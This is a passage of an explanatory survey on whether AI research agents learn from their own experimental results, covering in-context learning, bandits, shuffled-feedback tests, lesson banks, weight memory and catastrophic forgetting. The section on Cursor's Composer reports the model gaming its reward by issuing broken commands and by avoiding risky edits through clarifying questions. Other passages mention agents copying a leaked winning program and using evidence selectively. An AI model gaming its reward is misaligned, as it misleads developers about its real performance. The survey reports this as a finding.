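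Search finds what people decided but usually not why. A comment beside the 0.9 could give the reason in about 20 tokens. Failed attempts are mostly missing from the current code, though Git may contain some. An agent can use the same tools to search a research log, as LabBook's agents did, but only if somebody has kept one.

Search helps least with judgement. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes an earlier study of social-science research that separated tasks people can reduce to explicit steps from tasks that depend on expertise they can't fully put into words. The study concluded that agents were good at speed and coverage but struggled with tasks that depend on such expertise. In the example project, a search can find every place where the script drops a batch, but the agent still has to suspect that 40 missing questions might explain a surprising score.

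## Can a model learn from its own experiments without changing its weights?

A model learns from its experiments only if the results lead it to choose better ones, and a complete research log doesn't guarantee that. Studies from 2026 suggest that strong models can learn this way from text in their context, at least when results are plentiful and not very noisy. But some agents that improve over a long run of experiments do no better than a program that asks the same model many times from scratch and keeps the best answer.

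### How earlier results change the next proposal

If the context includes earlier trials and their scores, the scores can change the probabilities of the model's next tokens, and so which experiment it proposes, though the new proposal may not be better.

Researchers have several accounts of why in-context learning works. In the Bayesian account, a model learns during pretraining to work out what kind of text it is reading, because that helps it predict the next word. Examples in the context then shift its belief among possible explanations:

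p(next | history) = Σ p(next | h) × p(h | history)

Here h is one explanation of the history, such as "accuracy peaks at a learning rate of about 0.001", and the sum runs over all such explanations. Each new result adds weight to the explanations that predicted it. For an ideal reasoner of this kind, the order of independent results would not matter. *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work in which language models broke this rule once the context was long enough.

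Another account comes from small transformers trained on simple regression problems. Their layers can carry out something close to gradient descent, the usual training method, on the examples in the context without changing the stored weights. A simpler account is that some attention heads find an earlier passage that resembles the current one and copy what came next. Copying helps a model continue a lab's shorthand, but it helps less with choosing the next experiment, because the best one is usually not in the log.

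None of these accounts implies that a chatbot will be good at choosing experiments. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, point out that transformers can do Bayesian inference when trained for it, but don't necessarily gain this ability by learning to predict text.

### Five learning rates

Suppose the researcher and the model in the example project want to tune a small test model before their main runs. They have tried five learning rates, with one run each, and measured accuracy on 1,000 validation questions set aside for choices like this.

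| Learning rate | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 52.0% |
| 0.0003 | 61.0% |
| 0.001 | 66.5% |
| 0.003 | 65.5% |
| 0.01 | 31.0% |

Accuracy rises, levels off between 0.001 and 0.003, and collapses at 0.01. On a logarithmic scale, where these rates are about evenly spaced, a parabola through the three best points peaks near 0.0014 at about 66.8%. That is only 0.3 points above the best run. The standard error of a score near 66.5% on 1,000 questions is much larger:

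√(0.665 × 0.335 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 points

A good experimenter would probably try about 0.0015 next, with a new random seed. If the score is within a couple of points of the neighbouring scores, the pair can settle on that region and use the next run for something else.

A model can go wrong here in several ways. It might propose 0.001 again because that has the highest score, although a repeat with the same seed would add almost no information. It might treat the one-point lead over 0.003 as meaningful and move down to 0.0008. It might stop at 0.001 without testing anything between the two best rates. Or it might go back to 0.0003, a common default in published code, because its training makes that number likely.

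The researcher could check whether the model uses the scores by swapping them, so that 0.0001 appears to be the best rate and 0.001 the worst. A model that relies on the table should then propose a rate near 0.0001. If the model still proposes 0.0015, its choice comes from its training.

### Bandit tasks

Researchers often study exploration with multi-armed bandits, which take their name from slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms, each with an unknown chance of paying out, and learns only about the arm it picks. Picking the arm that looks best is exploitation, and picking another to learn more about it is exploration. *DORA Explorer* (2026) uses a standard measure called regret, which is the reward that the player loses by not always choosing the best arm:

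regret = T × μ* − E[μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T]

T is the number of choices, μ* is the average payout of the best arm, and μ₁ to μ_T are the average payouts of the arms chosen. If the best arm pays out 60% of the time and a model makes all 100 of its choices on an arm that pays out 50% of the time, its regret is 10. *DORA Explorer* also counts the runs in which a model never picks the best arm in the second half of the run, which identifies models that settle early on a mediocre arm.

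The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, a classical method, adds a bonus to each arm's average and picks the arm with the highest total. In a common version the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of choices so far and n is the number of times that arm has been chosen. Suppose arm A has succeeded in 6 of 10 tries and arm B in 1 of 2. A greedy player picks A, because its average is 0.6 and B's is 0.5. With the bonus, A totals about 1.3 and B about 2.1, so UCB picks B, which has a larger bonus because two tries are very little evidence.

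Most of the bandit results for language models come from older systems. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4, from 2023, explored better when its prompt told it to explore, and that models without such an instruction often committed early to a worse arm. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that most models showed the same greedy tendency and that training on bandit problems brought their regret close to that of UCB. It also questions whether low regret shows a robust exploration strategy, since a greedy player can do well on average.

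In a real project the options have meaningful names, and a model has associations with them before it sees any results. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) argues that these associations bias exploration, and the pull of 0.0003 in the example would be a case of this. Bandits also leave out much of what an experimenter does, such as using a result at one learning rate to predict results at nearby rates, or thinking of an option that nobody listed.

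### Shuffling and hiding the results

In a shuffled-feedback test, the harness runs the experiments as usual but mixes up the outcomes before showing them to the model. The history keeps the same length and the same number of successes, but it no longer shows which experiments succeeded. If the model's later choices are just as good as they are with the real outcomes, it was not learning from the outcomes.

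Gupta and colleagues tested this in 2025 on a genetics problem. An agent had to find genes that produce a certain effect in cells when researchers suppress them. It could test 128 of more than 18,000 genes in each of five rounds, and the harness looked up the outcomes in existing data. Across five data sets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 53.1 such genes when given the true outcomes and 54.1 when given shuffled ones. Two small open-weight models, from the Llama and Qwen families, also did no better with the true outcomes than with shuffled ones.

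Gupta and colleagues also gave two classical search methods the small models' internal representation of each gene. The better method beat the language model in nine of ten comparisons. The representations therefore contained information that could have guided the search, but the models did not combine it with the feedback.

Those models date from 2024. Wainrib and colleagues, at the biotechnology company Owkin, ran a similar test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. The agent looked for genes that, when switched off, change a particular feature of a cell, such as the brightness of its nucleus. It could test 1,000 of about 8,000 genes, in ten rounds of 100. The table gives the average number of hits over ten features, with ten runs for each.

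| What the agent saw | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No outcomes | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Shuffled outcomes | Not tested | 18.4 |
| True outcomes | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| True outcomes, more measurements and a list of hypotheses | Not tested | 31.4 |

Choosing genes at random yielded 11.0 hits. Sonnet 4.6 found 44% more hits when given the true outcomes than when given none, and the gap widened from round to round. Its written reasoning shows that once a gene from a protein complex was a hit, the agent tested the other members of that complex.

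On the three features where Wainrib and colleagues found the least structure to exploit, the agent found about 25% to 40% fewer hits with shuffled outcomes than with none, because false successes led it to pursue particular gene families. Comparing only true and shuffled outcomes can therefore overstate the benefit of feedback, since part of the gap may be harm from the false results.

Sonnet 4.5 gained only 1.7 hits from seeing the true outcomes, which could be chance. About 45% of the genes it proposed in that condition were real but missing from the library, and the harness replaced them with random ones. Wainrib and colleagues suggest that models can act on feedback only once they are capable enough. The two versions differ in many ways, though, so sticking to the gene list more closely may not explain all of the improvement.

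The harness also did some of the analysis by counting the first letters of the successful genes' names and showing the agent the most common ones, which is a bit like drawing the learning-rate curve for it. The outcomes were clean hits and misses from stored data. Wainrib and colleagues acknowledge that noise could reduce the benefit, and in the example project differences of two points are noise.

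In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) tested more models on 20 gene screens with the same budget of 1,000 genes. All the language models did worse when the researchers hid the outcomes but kept the list of tested genes, so the ability to learn from results is not unique to Claude, but the gains were limited.

A much smaller model gained far more from feedback. Edwards and colleagues, at the drug company Genentech, trained AssayFormer, a transformer with 4.4 million weights, on 1,349 earlier screens. The last stage of training rewarded it only for hits beyond those that a version without feedback would have found. In one screen, the first 300 genes included 24 hits. The next batch of 100 contained 11 hits when AssayFormer could see those results and 7 when it could not. AssayFormer improved with more training screens but not with more weights.

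The best system used a language model for the first three rounds and AssayFormer for the other seven. After testing about 5% of the genes, it had found 27.7% of the hits, 5.67 times as many as random choice would have found. The language model contributed broad knowledge of biology before there were any results to learn from. AssayFormer's weights do not change during a screen, so a model with fixed weights can learn well from its own experiments if its training taught it how.

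*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) supports this outside biology. It found that frontier models had considerable room to improve at using feedback over several turns of a hard reasoning task. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on such exchanges improved its use of feedback, even on kinds of tasks absent from the training. AI research is a harder case because few large collections of finished projects have a known outcome for each decision.

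### Loops that try to raise a score

In an optimisation loop, the model proposes a change, a program scores it, and the score goes into the context for the next proposal. *Dynamic Adaptation of the LLM Context for Generating Routines with Coupled Semantics* (2026) tested such a loop on four coding problems, including solving a maze and packing circles. Without structured feedback about what had gone wrong, results fell by 11% to 31%, close to the level of random selection.

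That system also used simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck, to choose which earlier program to build on. When it always built on the best program so far, results fell by 16% on the maze and 9% on the circles. A developer can thus build some exploration into the harness, so that it happens even if the model tends to favor the best program so far.

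*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) found that feedback made no detectable difference across 36 sets of protein measurements. An agent that repeatedly saw new results and revised its approach did about as well as one that gave a single recommendation at the start. The difference in how well they ranked the proteins was −0.011 on a transformed correlation scale, with an interval from −0.028 to +0.007. Random edits also did about as well. According to the paper, this does not prove the methods equal.

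The gene experiments may have come out better because a gene's name connects it to a large literature, so a hit in one complex suggests the other genes in that complex. A protein variant may be just a sequence with a few letters changed, which gives a language model less to generalise from. No experiment has tested this explanation. If it is right, feedback on AI research should help most where results relate to well-known ideas, such as learning rates, and least where the pattern is new.

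Some comparisons can't show whether a model learned. Queen and colleagues report that a coding agent that tried the variable-star task once reached 80.9% balanced accuracy, about three percentage points less than the same kind of agent run in a loop. The agent in the loop may have learned from its failures, or it may have had more chances to succeed.

### Lessons and playbooks

Developers often have an agent or a second model read the record of a batch of experiments and write down general lessons, which the harness puts into later contexts. People call the collection of lessons a lesson bank or a playbook. In the terms of Huang and colleagues, this process turns episodic records into facts and skills.

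A model could condense the learning-rate table into this lesson: "For the small test model, accuracy is flat from 0.001 to 0.003 and collapses by 0.01. Ignore differences under two points." This is shorter than five training logs and might help with a similar model. But "use 0.001" would be a poor lesson, because it leaves out the range, the noise and the model size the result applies to.

How much an agent can learn this way depends on the feedback it gets. *Learning on the Job* gives its agents feedback only after each task ends. The weaker kind tells the agent whether it solved the task, as a customer might, and the stronger kind gives the right answer, as an expert reviewer might. A program generates both kinds without errors, but real reviewers make mistakes. In a training experiment, the feedback is usually only a noisy score.

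The measured gains from lessons are modest. In the study by Wainrib and colleagues, the agent that found 31.4 hits kept a register of hypotheses, each with a confidence level and a status such as active, weakened or abandoned. It rewrote the register after every round and could mark a line of inquiry as exhausted. It found 2.1 more hits than the agent with only the outcomes, but it also saw ten more measurements for each gene, so nobody knows how much the register contributed.

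LabBook's experiments measured the effect of the written summary separately. The summary raised scores when the agent could also search the full log, but did not help on its own.

Lessons can also fail to help. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built an agent that follows the scientific method to write an algorithm for finding the DNA patterns that proteins bind to. Before each experiment, the agent wrote a hypothesis and predicted the score. Afterwards it compared the prediction with the result, and it kept a notebook of what it had tested and what the results meant. Its algorithm outperformed a standard tool, so Smith wanted to know which parts of the method were responsible.

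Smith registered a plan in advance and removed the parts one at a time. He ran each version ten times with the model GLM-4.7, with 15 experiments per run. The score measures how well the algorithm separates real binding sites from other DNA, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Version of the agent | Average best score after 15 experiments |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.794 |
| No notebook | 0.849 |
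| No predictions | 0.843 |
| No comparison of predictions with results | 0.854 |
| None of the method | 0.846 |
| Only the problem, the scoring interface, a baseline and the last attempt | 0.890 |

None of the removals lowered the score. With ten runs per version, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.063 or more, so it does not show that the notebook by itself lowered the score. The gap between the full method and the barest version is larger than that.

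The predictions give more direct evidence about learning. Depending on the version, 32% to 61% of scores fell inside the range the agent predicted, and most of the rest fell below it. The agent could read its earlier predictions and results, but its predictions never became more accurate over a run. A researcher who kept overestimating their ideas by the same amount would usually start to correct for it.

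Smith suggests that a context full of one approach makes the model likely to continue with it. Agents may also draw the wrong lessons. Queen and colleagues cite analyses of AI research agents that used evidence selectively or kept a belief after results had contradicted it. A lesson bank would carry such a belief into every later session.

Developers can also train a model on past experiments, but that changes its weights. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) does this to improve a model's proposals more than putting the records in its context does.

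### When search does the work

Smith also asked GLM-4.7 for a solution about 200 times, each time with no memory of earlier attempts. The best of 15 such attempts has an expected score of about 0.846. Seven of the ten versions of the loop failed to beat this when the fresh attempts used the simpler of two prompts. The full method did clearly worse, and one run used about 111 million tokens, compared with 15 million for 15 fresh attempts.

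This is search, in which a model makes many proposals and a score filters them. If each proposal has a chance p of being a real improvement, the chance of at least one among n independent proposals is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each proposal has a 5% chance of success, fifteen proposals give a 54% chance of at least one success and fifty give 92%, even if the model learns nothing between them. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, generated about 2 million programs for a single mathematical problem, according to Smith. Such systems also put successful programs back into the prompt, so they combine search with some learning from context.

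Search depends on a score that is quick to obtain and reliable. A training run in the example project takes a night, so testing fifteen proposals would take about two weeks. A noisy score also makes the winner look too good. If fifteen settings are equally good and each score has a random error of 1.5 points, the highest-scoring one will appear about 2.6 points better than it is.

A precise score can also mislead if it measures the wrong thing. One of Smith's runs with the barest prompt reached 0.999 on the 15 data sets used to score the agents. The advantage of reading the last attempt did not carry over to 53 other sets, where the best program from that version scored 0.874, compared with 0.877 for the full method and 0.876 for the fresh attempts. In a run of another version, the score on these other sets fell from 0.844 to 0.699 as the agent kept improving the score it could see.

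Smith concludes that automated research is "sampling, selection, and remixing". That is too broad a conclusion for a single-author preprint that tested one model on one task. GLM-4.7 may also be below the level at which feedback starts to help, as Sonnet 4.5 apparently was in the gene experiments. But every claim that a model learns from its experiments should have to hold up in a comparison with fresh attempts, and few published systems include one.

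### A test that tells learning from search

To separate the two, a developer can run the same model under four conditions, with the same starting code and the same number of experiments.

| Condition | What a tie with the true history would mean |
|---|---|
| True history of trials and scores | (the reference) |
| List of past trials without scores | The scores did not help |
| History with shuffled scores | The model did not use which trial got which score |
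| Independent fresh attempts, keeping the best | Search alone explains the result |

The developer should then score the final products on data that no agent saw. A tie is also meaningful only if there were enough runs. Smith estimated that detecting some of the smaller differences would take up to 45 runs per version.

The best score so far is a poor sign of learning because it never falls, even when the proposals are random. The average quality of new proposals is more informative. In the tenth round, a model that learns from earlier scores should make better proposals than the same model without them. Comparing its tenth round with its first is less reliable because the easy finds can run out. In a gene screen, an agent without feedback found five hits in its first round but only one in its tenth.

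Hiding the history takes some care. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* reports that in one normal run, 57.9% of the agents' commands with identifiable targets went to the shared record files. Removing the records from the prompt would not have been enough, so the researchers also had to block those commands. In Smith's experiment, two supposedly fresh attempts submitted copies of an earlier winning program after a leak let them read the leaderboard. Smith deleted all 36 runs from that period.

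Running these four conditions on the example project would take months, since each experiment takes a night. Gupta, Wainrib and their colleagues avoided this problem by looking up outcomes in existing data. An AI laboratory could do the same with its records of past training runs. The agent would propose a setting and the harness would return the stored score within seconds, but the agent could choose only among settings that somebody had already tried.

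## When does learning in the weights beat reading from context?

Most of the methods so far keep a model's weights fixed and try to give it better text. A developer could instead train the model on the project's record, so that it knows the contents without reading them. In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) made one of the cleanest comparisons of the two approaches by giving one model the same information through its weights, its context window or a search, and then asking it the same questions.

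### Training a model to answer without its notes

The team from Amazon and George Washington University used HaluMem, a benchmark of long artificial conversations between users and an assistant. Each of the eight users had 109 to 136 sessions, about a million tokens in all. After every session the model answered questions about what the user had said, 1,438 in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the answers and gave no partial credit. The team used Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion weights, for everything else.

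After each session, Qwen wrote down the important facts as dated sentences. A text memory stores and searches these sentences. For the weight memory, Qwen turned them into practice questions instead. Some asked for a fact in several different ways. Others stated it wrongly, so that the right answer was a correction, or asked about something the user had never mentioned, so that the right answer was a refusal. Training then went as follows:

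1. The student, which is Qwen plus a small adapter for that one user, answers a question without seeing any notes.
2. The teacher, which is Qwen without the adapter, reads recent notes and the question. For each token in the student's answer, it computes the probabilities it would have given to every possible token at that point.
3. Training adjusts the adapter to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

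This is on-policy self-distillation. "Self" means that teacher and student are the same model, and "on-policy" means that the student practises on its own answers. The quantity that training reduces is:

loss = average over questions of Σᵢ KL(teacher's probabilities for token i ‖ student's probabilities for token i)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the question is which cut-off the example project uses, and the student has written "0." so far. The teacher has the notes in its context and gives "9" a probability of 95%, while the student gives it 20%. If all other tokens count as one alternative, the KL penalty is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.20) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.80), or about 1.34. Once the student reaches 90%, the penalty is about 0.02.

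The table gives the share of correct answers, in percent, overall and for three of the six question types.

| Method | All questions | Basic facts | Facts that changed | Things never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight memory (self-distillation) | 59.9 | 54.3 | 29.8 | 81.7 |
| Extracted notes in context | 51.9 | 50.2 | 18.1 | 70.5 |
| Raw dialogue in context | 51.3 | 50.5 | 18.1 | 69.3 |
| Retrieval | 47.8 | 33.8 | 26.6 | 89.1 |
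| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions | 36.9 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 88.8 |
| Weight memory, with answers checked against the notes | 66.1 | 59.2 | 35.1 | 99.4 |

Weight memory beat retrieval for all eight users. The 23-point gap between weight memory and ordinary fine-tuning is larger than the gap between any two text methods, so how a developer trains the model matters at least as much as where the facts are stored. In an early test on a single session, a version that learned from the teacher's written answers scored 47%, compared with 61% for the version that learned from its own, and sometimes repeated itself.

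Surprisingly, the student outscored the same model reading the notes. Fang and colleagues suggest that training on many paraphrases averages out errors in the notes, and that the student never has to find one fact among hundreds. The set-up supports the second explanation, because the teacher read at most 12,000 characters (perhaps 3,000 tokens) at a time, while the models with full notes or dialogue in context read around 240,000 tokens per question.

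If so, models that read long texts well should gain less from weight memory, and the tests on other sizes of Qwen suggest they do. Weight memory beat the notes in context by 9.4 points on the model with 4 billion weights, 8.0 on the one with 9 billion and only 1.2 on the one with 27 billion. Ordinary fine-tuning also caught up, rising from 15.9% on the smallest model to 58.3% on the largest. Nobody has run the comparison on a flagship model.

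### How each memory ages

Fang and colleagues asked the questions again 20 to 100 sessions after the answer first appeared.

| Sessions since the answer appeared | Weight memory | Retrieval | Weight memory with checking | Weight memory: invented or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 47.8% | 66.1% | 33.0% |
| 20 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 56.2% | 49.8% |
| 40 | 36.0% | 42.2% | 51.6% | 53.7% |
| 60 | 33.6% | 42.3% | 50.9% | 57.2% |
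| 80 | 32.4% | 40.1% | 48.4% | 54.7% |
| 100 | 32.6% | 36.5% | 43.3% | 51.7% |

The context window keeps facts perfectly until they drop out of it. Accuracy collapsed by 40 sessions when the context held the raw dialogue, and by about 60 when it held the more compact notes. Retrieval declined slowly, because a search finds an old sentence about as easily as a new one. Weight memory lost a third of its accuracy within 20 sessions, and retrieval had overtaken it by then. The last rows rest on fewer questions (178 at 100 sessions), so small differences there mean little.

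As the student lost facts, it mostly replaced correct answers with wrong ones and left about as few questions unanswered as before. It also made up details that the user had never given, such as a salary or a body weight, and sometimes gave a different figure when asked again later. A text system can search its notes and report that it found nothing, but an adapter can't be searched for a missing entry. The student learned to decline to answer, to the extent it did, from the practice questions about unrecorded things. In a version trained without them, accuracy on such questions fell from 88% to under 4%.

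The two memories fail on different questions, so combining them makes sense. Fang and colleagues first tried to predict from the question whether the weight memory would answer correctly. The four signals they tried, including the model's confidence, gained about one point at most. It worked better to let the weight memory answer first and then search the notes for evidence. If the notes did not support the first answer, the original model answered again from the notes. This method kept 38% of the first answers and raised the overall score by 6.2 points. However, it lowered the score on questions with a false premise from 76.0% to 66.1%, so checking also replaced some good answers.

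### From personal facts to a research project

Some project memory resembles the facts in these conversations. A model could turn a dated entry such as "We set the cut-off to 0.9 because 0.8 removed worked sums" into practice questions. The results suggest that an adapter could hold a few weeks of such entries, but that the model would still need the written log to catch missing or invented facts.

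These results are less informative about a project whose facts keep changing. On a smaller test that Fang and colleagues built to cover this case, text methods scored between 66% and 69% on stable facts but 31% on changing ones, while the weight memory dropped from about 30% to 8%. The example project is on the fourth version of its data set, and an adapter that still gave the accuracy from the second version would be worse than no adapter.

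A research project also produces far more text. A HaluMem session has about 8,000 tokens, so the 20 sessions in which weight memory lost its lead come to about 170,000 tokens. The example project's trimmed record is about that long, at 143,000 tokens, and the full record is 35 times longer. If forgetting depends mainly on how much new material the adapter takes in, training it on the full record would make it forget the first week's facts long before the third week.

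Weight memory takes more resources to write but fewer to read. Fang and colleagues estimate that it uses fewer total tokens than reading the full history after about 600 questions, but fewer than retrieval only after roughly 100,000. The example project's 3,000 turns would pass the first threshold but fall far short of the second. The estimate counts only tokens and leaves out the computing needed for training.

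Like other memory tests, HaluMem asks the model questions, but an agent about to change the filter gets no question to prompt its memory. A fact in the weights might affect its choice anyway, which would be an advantage over a log that nobody opens. Fang and colleagues did not test this. ImprintBench, the benchmark in *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, is designed to test for this. It checks whether a system brings up a fact that is only implicitly relevant, combines new facts with old knowledge, and recognises gaps in what it knows.

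### Does a model generalise better from reading or from training?

A fact is more useful if the model can draw conclusions from it. Suppose the log contains the sentence "Run 7 used the second version of the data set." A model with the log in context can easily answer the reverse question, which runs used the second version. A model trained on the sentence may be able to complete it but fail to answer that question.

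Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave large pretrained models the same information from new data sets, either in context or through fine-tuning, and asked questions that required different kinds of inference. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from context, though fine-tuned models could make some reversals (inferring "B is A" from "A is B") when the fact belonged to a larger structure of knowledge. The researchers improved fine-tuning by having the model draw inferences while it could see the information, then adding those inferences to the training data. Fang and colleagues similarly found that training on raw notes or dialogue carried over poorly to answering questions, while training on question-and-answer pairs worked.

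Learning in the weights can do better when a model has to learn one pattern well. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models artificial languages with a fixed grammar. On new sentences from the same language, fine-tuning beat in-context learning in most models. Models of different sizes performed similarly after fine-tuning, but their performance varied a lot when they learned from context. The comparison across models limited the context to 32 examples, because the smaller context windows could hold no more, so it doesn't show what a flagship model would do with thousands.

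Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) found in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that fine-tuned models can generalise well outside the material they trained on. They tested fine-tuning and in-context learning on the same models, which ranged from 125 million to 30 billion weights. Earlier studies had used models of different sizes for the two methods, which partly explains the older belief that fine-tuned models cope badly with unfamiliar material.

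These studies used different tasks, so they don't settle which method is better in general. They suggest that context suits a few facts that the model must use in new ways, and that training suits a regular pattern with many examples. Most of what a three-week project teaches is the first kind. For example, the 0.9 cut-off has one reason, which someone discovered once. Training would better suit a laboratory's habits for writing experiment code, which are repeated over hundreds of projects.

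### What catastrophic forgetting costs

Training on project material can also damage what the model already knew. Each training step moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error on the current material. The gradient is a list of numbers that gives, for each weight, how fast the error would rise if that weight increased. Write g_new for the gradient on the new material, g_old for the gradient on an old skill, and η for the size of the step. One step then changes the error on the old skill by about:

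change in old error ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradient of its error is g_old = (1, 2) on old material and g_new = (1, −3) on new material. Their dot product is 1 − 6 = −5, so a step of 0.01 that reduces the new error raises the old error by about 0.05. Pretraining mixes material of every kind, so later steps soon repair such damage, but in a project the new material arrives alone. For a skill the model has learned thoroughly, g_old is close to zero and a single step does little harm, but the harm grows as repeated steps move the weights further from where they started.

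Researchers measure the damage by testing every old task again at the end. If R(i, k) is the score on task k after training on task i, and there are K tasks, the usual measure is:

backward transfer = average over the first K − 1 tasks of [R(K, k) − R(k, k)]

Suppose a model's score on its first task falls from 60 just after the model learns it to 45 at the end, and its score on its second task falls from 50 to 40 over the same stages. Its backward transfer is (−15 − 10) / 2 = −12.5.

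*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* ran this kind of test on Qwen3-8B with three unrelated tasks in a row: using software tools, answering questions about finance, and answering questions about biology. Forgetting also happened outside the weights. GEPA, a method that leaves the weights alone and keeps rewriting the model's standing instructions, raised the finance score by almost 40% and then lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage. ACE, which maintains a written playbook, did slightly better but also fell back. Both methods edit a single text for each new task, so whatever helped with the last one can disappear. A research log avoids this if agents only add entries, but it gets longer.

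Self-distillation was the most stable method in the Qwen3-8B experiment, and the only one to finish with all three scores at or above their starting level. The teacher was the model as it stood after the previous task, which pulls the student back towards its earlier behaviour. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), which introduced the method for continual learning, used a different teacher, which is given an expert's worked example that the student doesn't get.

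But that pull also makes it harder to replace a fact that is no longer true, which the study calls "catastrophic memorizing". Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for each correct answer, handled changed facts best but was sensitive to noise in the reward. A research project has both problems, because its facts change and a two-point difference in its main score may be due to chance.

Fang and colleagues found the same trade-off over many more updates. When they used the latest student as the next teacher, errors built up from session to session. Using the original model as the teacher instead gained about 14 points over the first ten sessions. Replay, a common precaution in which the model keeps practising old material, raised accuracy after 100 sessions from 27% to 32%, but accuracy on changed facts dropped sharply because the practice taught the model outdated values.

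In practice, a developer who wants frequent training has to keep old data, train on it again, decide which of it has expired, and test each new version for lost skills. In the position paper *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) propose training less often. An agent would store new experience in an external memory, use it immediately by reading it from context, and train the main model only occasionally, on what had proved useful. They argue that this would combine quick adaptation with stable skills, but they don't test the design.

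### Between context and weights

Several methods try to get some of the benefit of training without changing the whole model. One of them, Cartridges, introduced in 2025, builds on the KV cache, the keys and values a model stores for the text in its context. This cache normally grows with the text, but a Cartridge is a much smaller set of keys and values that a developer trains for a collection of documents. The model generates practice conversations about the documents, and training adjusts the Cartridge until the model's predictions with it match its predictions with the full documents in context. The model's own weights stay fixed, and a later session can load the Cartridge without reading the documents.

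In the tests on Qwen3-8B, Cartridges made the model more efficient but didn't help it much with new tasks, partly because each stage trained a new Cartridge on top of the original model, so learning couldn't accumulate across stages. Cartridges look most useful for material that many sessions read and nobody changes, such as the ten papers in the example project. They would be a poor choice for the code, since each edit would make the Cartridge out of date.

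Sparse memory fine-tuning changes only a few of a model's weights. It needs a model with memory layers, which hold many slots and use only a small share of them for any input. Training updates only the slots that the new material activates much more than ordinary text does, so most old knowledge stays untouched. Lin and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2025, taught models new facts and then tested them on older general-knowledge questions. Scores on the old questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, by 71% with an adapter and by 11% with the sparse method, although all three had learned the new facts equally well. Few models have memory layers, so a research group usually can't apply the method to the model it already uses.

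With test-time training, the model changes some of its weights while it reads. The version tested on Qwen3-8B resets them after each input, so it could not carry anything from one task to the next, and its scores were mostly flat. Google's Titans, from the end of 2024, adds a small memory network that updates as the model reads, with larger changes for unexpected text. After fine-tuning on BABILong, the test about people moving between rooms, Titans answered more than 90% of questions correctly at a million tokens. However, its largest version had only 760 million weights. Such a memory is also expensive to serve, because providers save money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once, which is harder when every project has its own.

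Hope, a later design from the same team, updates different parts of the network at different speeds. In one experiment, a model learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little written material, from text in its context. An ordinary model lost much of its Manchu when it went on to learn Kalamang. With three layers of memory added, the model nearly matched its score from learning Manchu alone.

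### A coding model that changes every five hours

Cursor, the company behind the code editor of that name, already trains its own deployed coding model, Composer, frequently on what users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. The company collects billions of tokens of use, turns users' reactions into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version for lost skills and releases it if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours.

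In a trial that compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest and the company measured them itself, but they show that a developer can update a model's weights several times a day, using live use as training data, without an obvious loss of older skills, provided it tests each version.

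Composer also learned behaviors that Cursor did not want. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a bad score. Later it learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was never penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. Somebody would need to watch for similar shortcuts in an agent that trained itself on its own research, and a subtle bias in which experiments it proposes would be harder to spot than a falling number of edits.

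Composer learns from all its users at once, so training improves its programming in general but doesn't teach it any single project. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and they need large batches to see progress. At 5.85 million tokens each, about 170 projects like the example would produce one billion. Rewards from such projects would also come more slowly, since a user reacts to an edit within an hour, while a training run takes a night and may not show whether the idea was good. Cursor is exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which would be closer to a model that knows its own workplace.

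### Can expertise be held as text?

Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that a context window can hold information, but that new understanding has to go into the weights. His example is that no system of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old who has spent 20 years in a field.

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, imagines a language model whose training data contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Its developers put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer directly. He predicts that the model would fail. Every sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar idea to another. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is.

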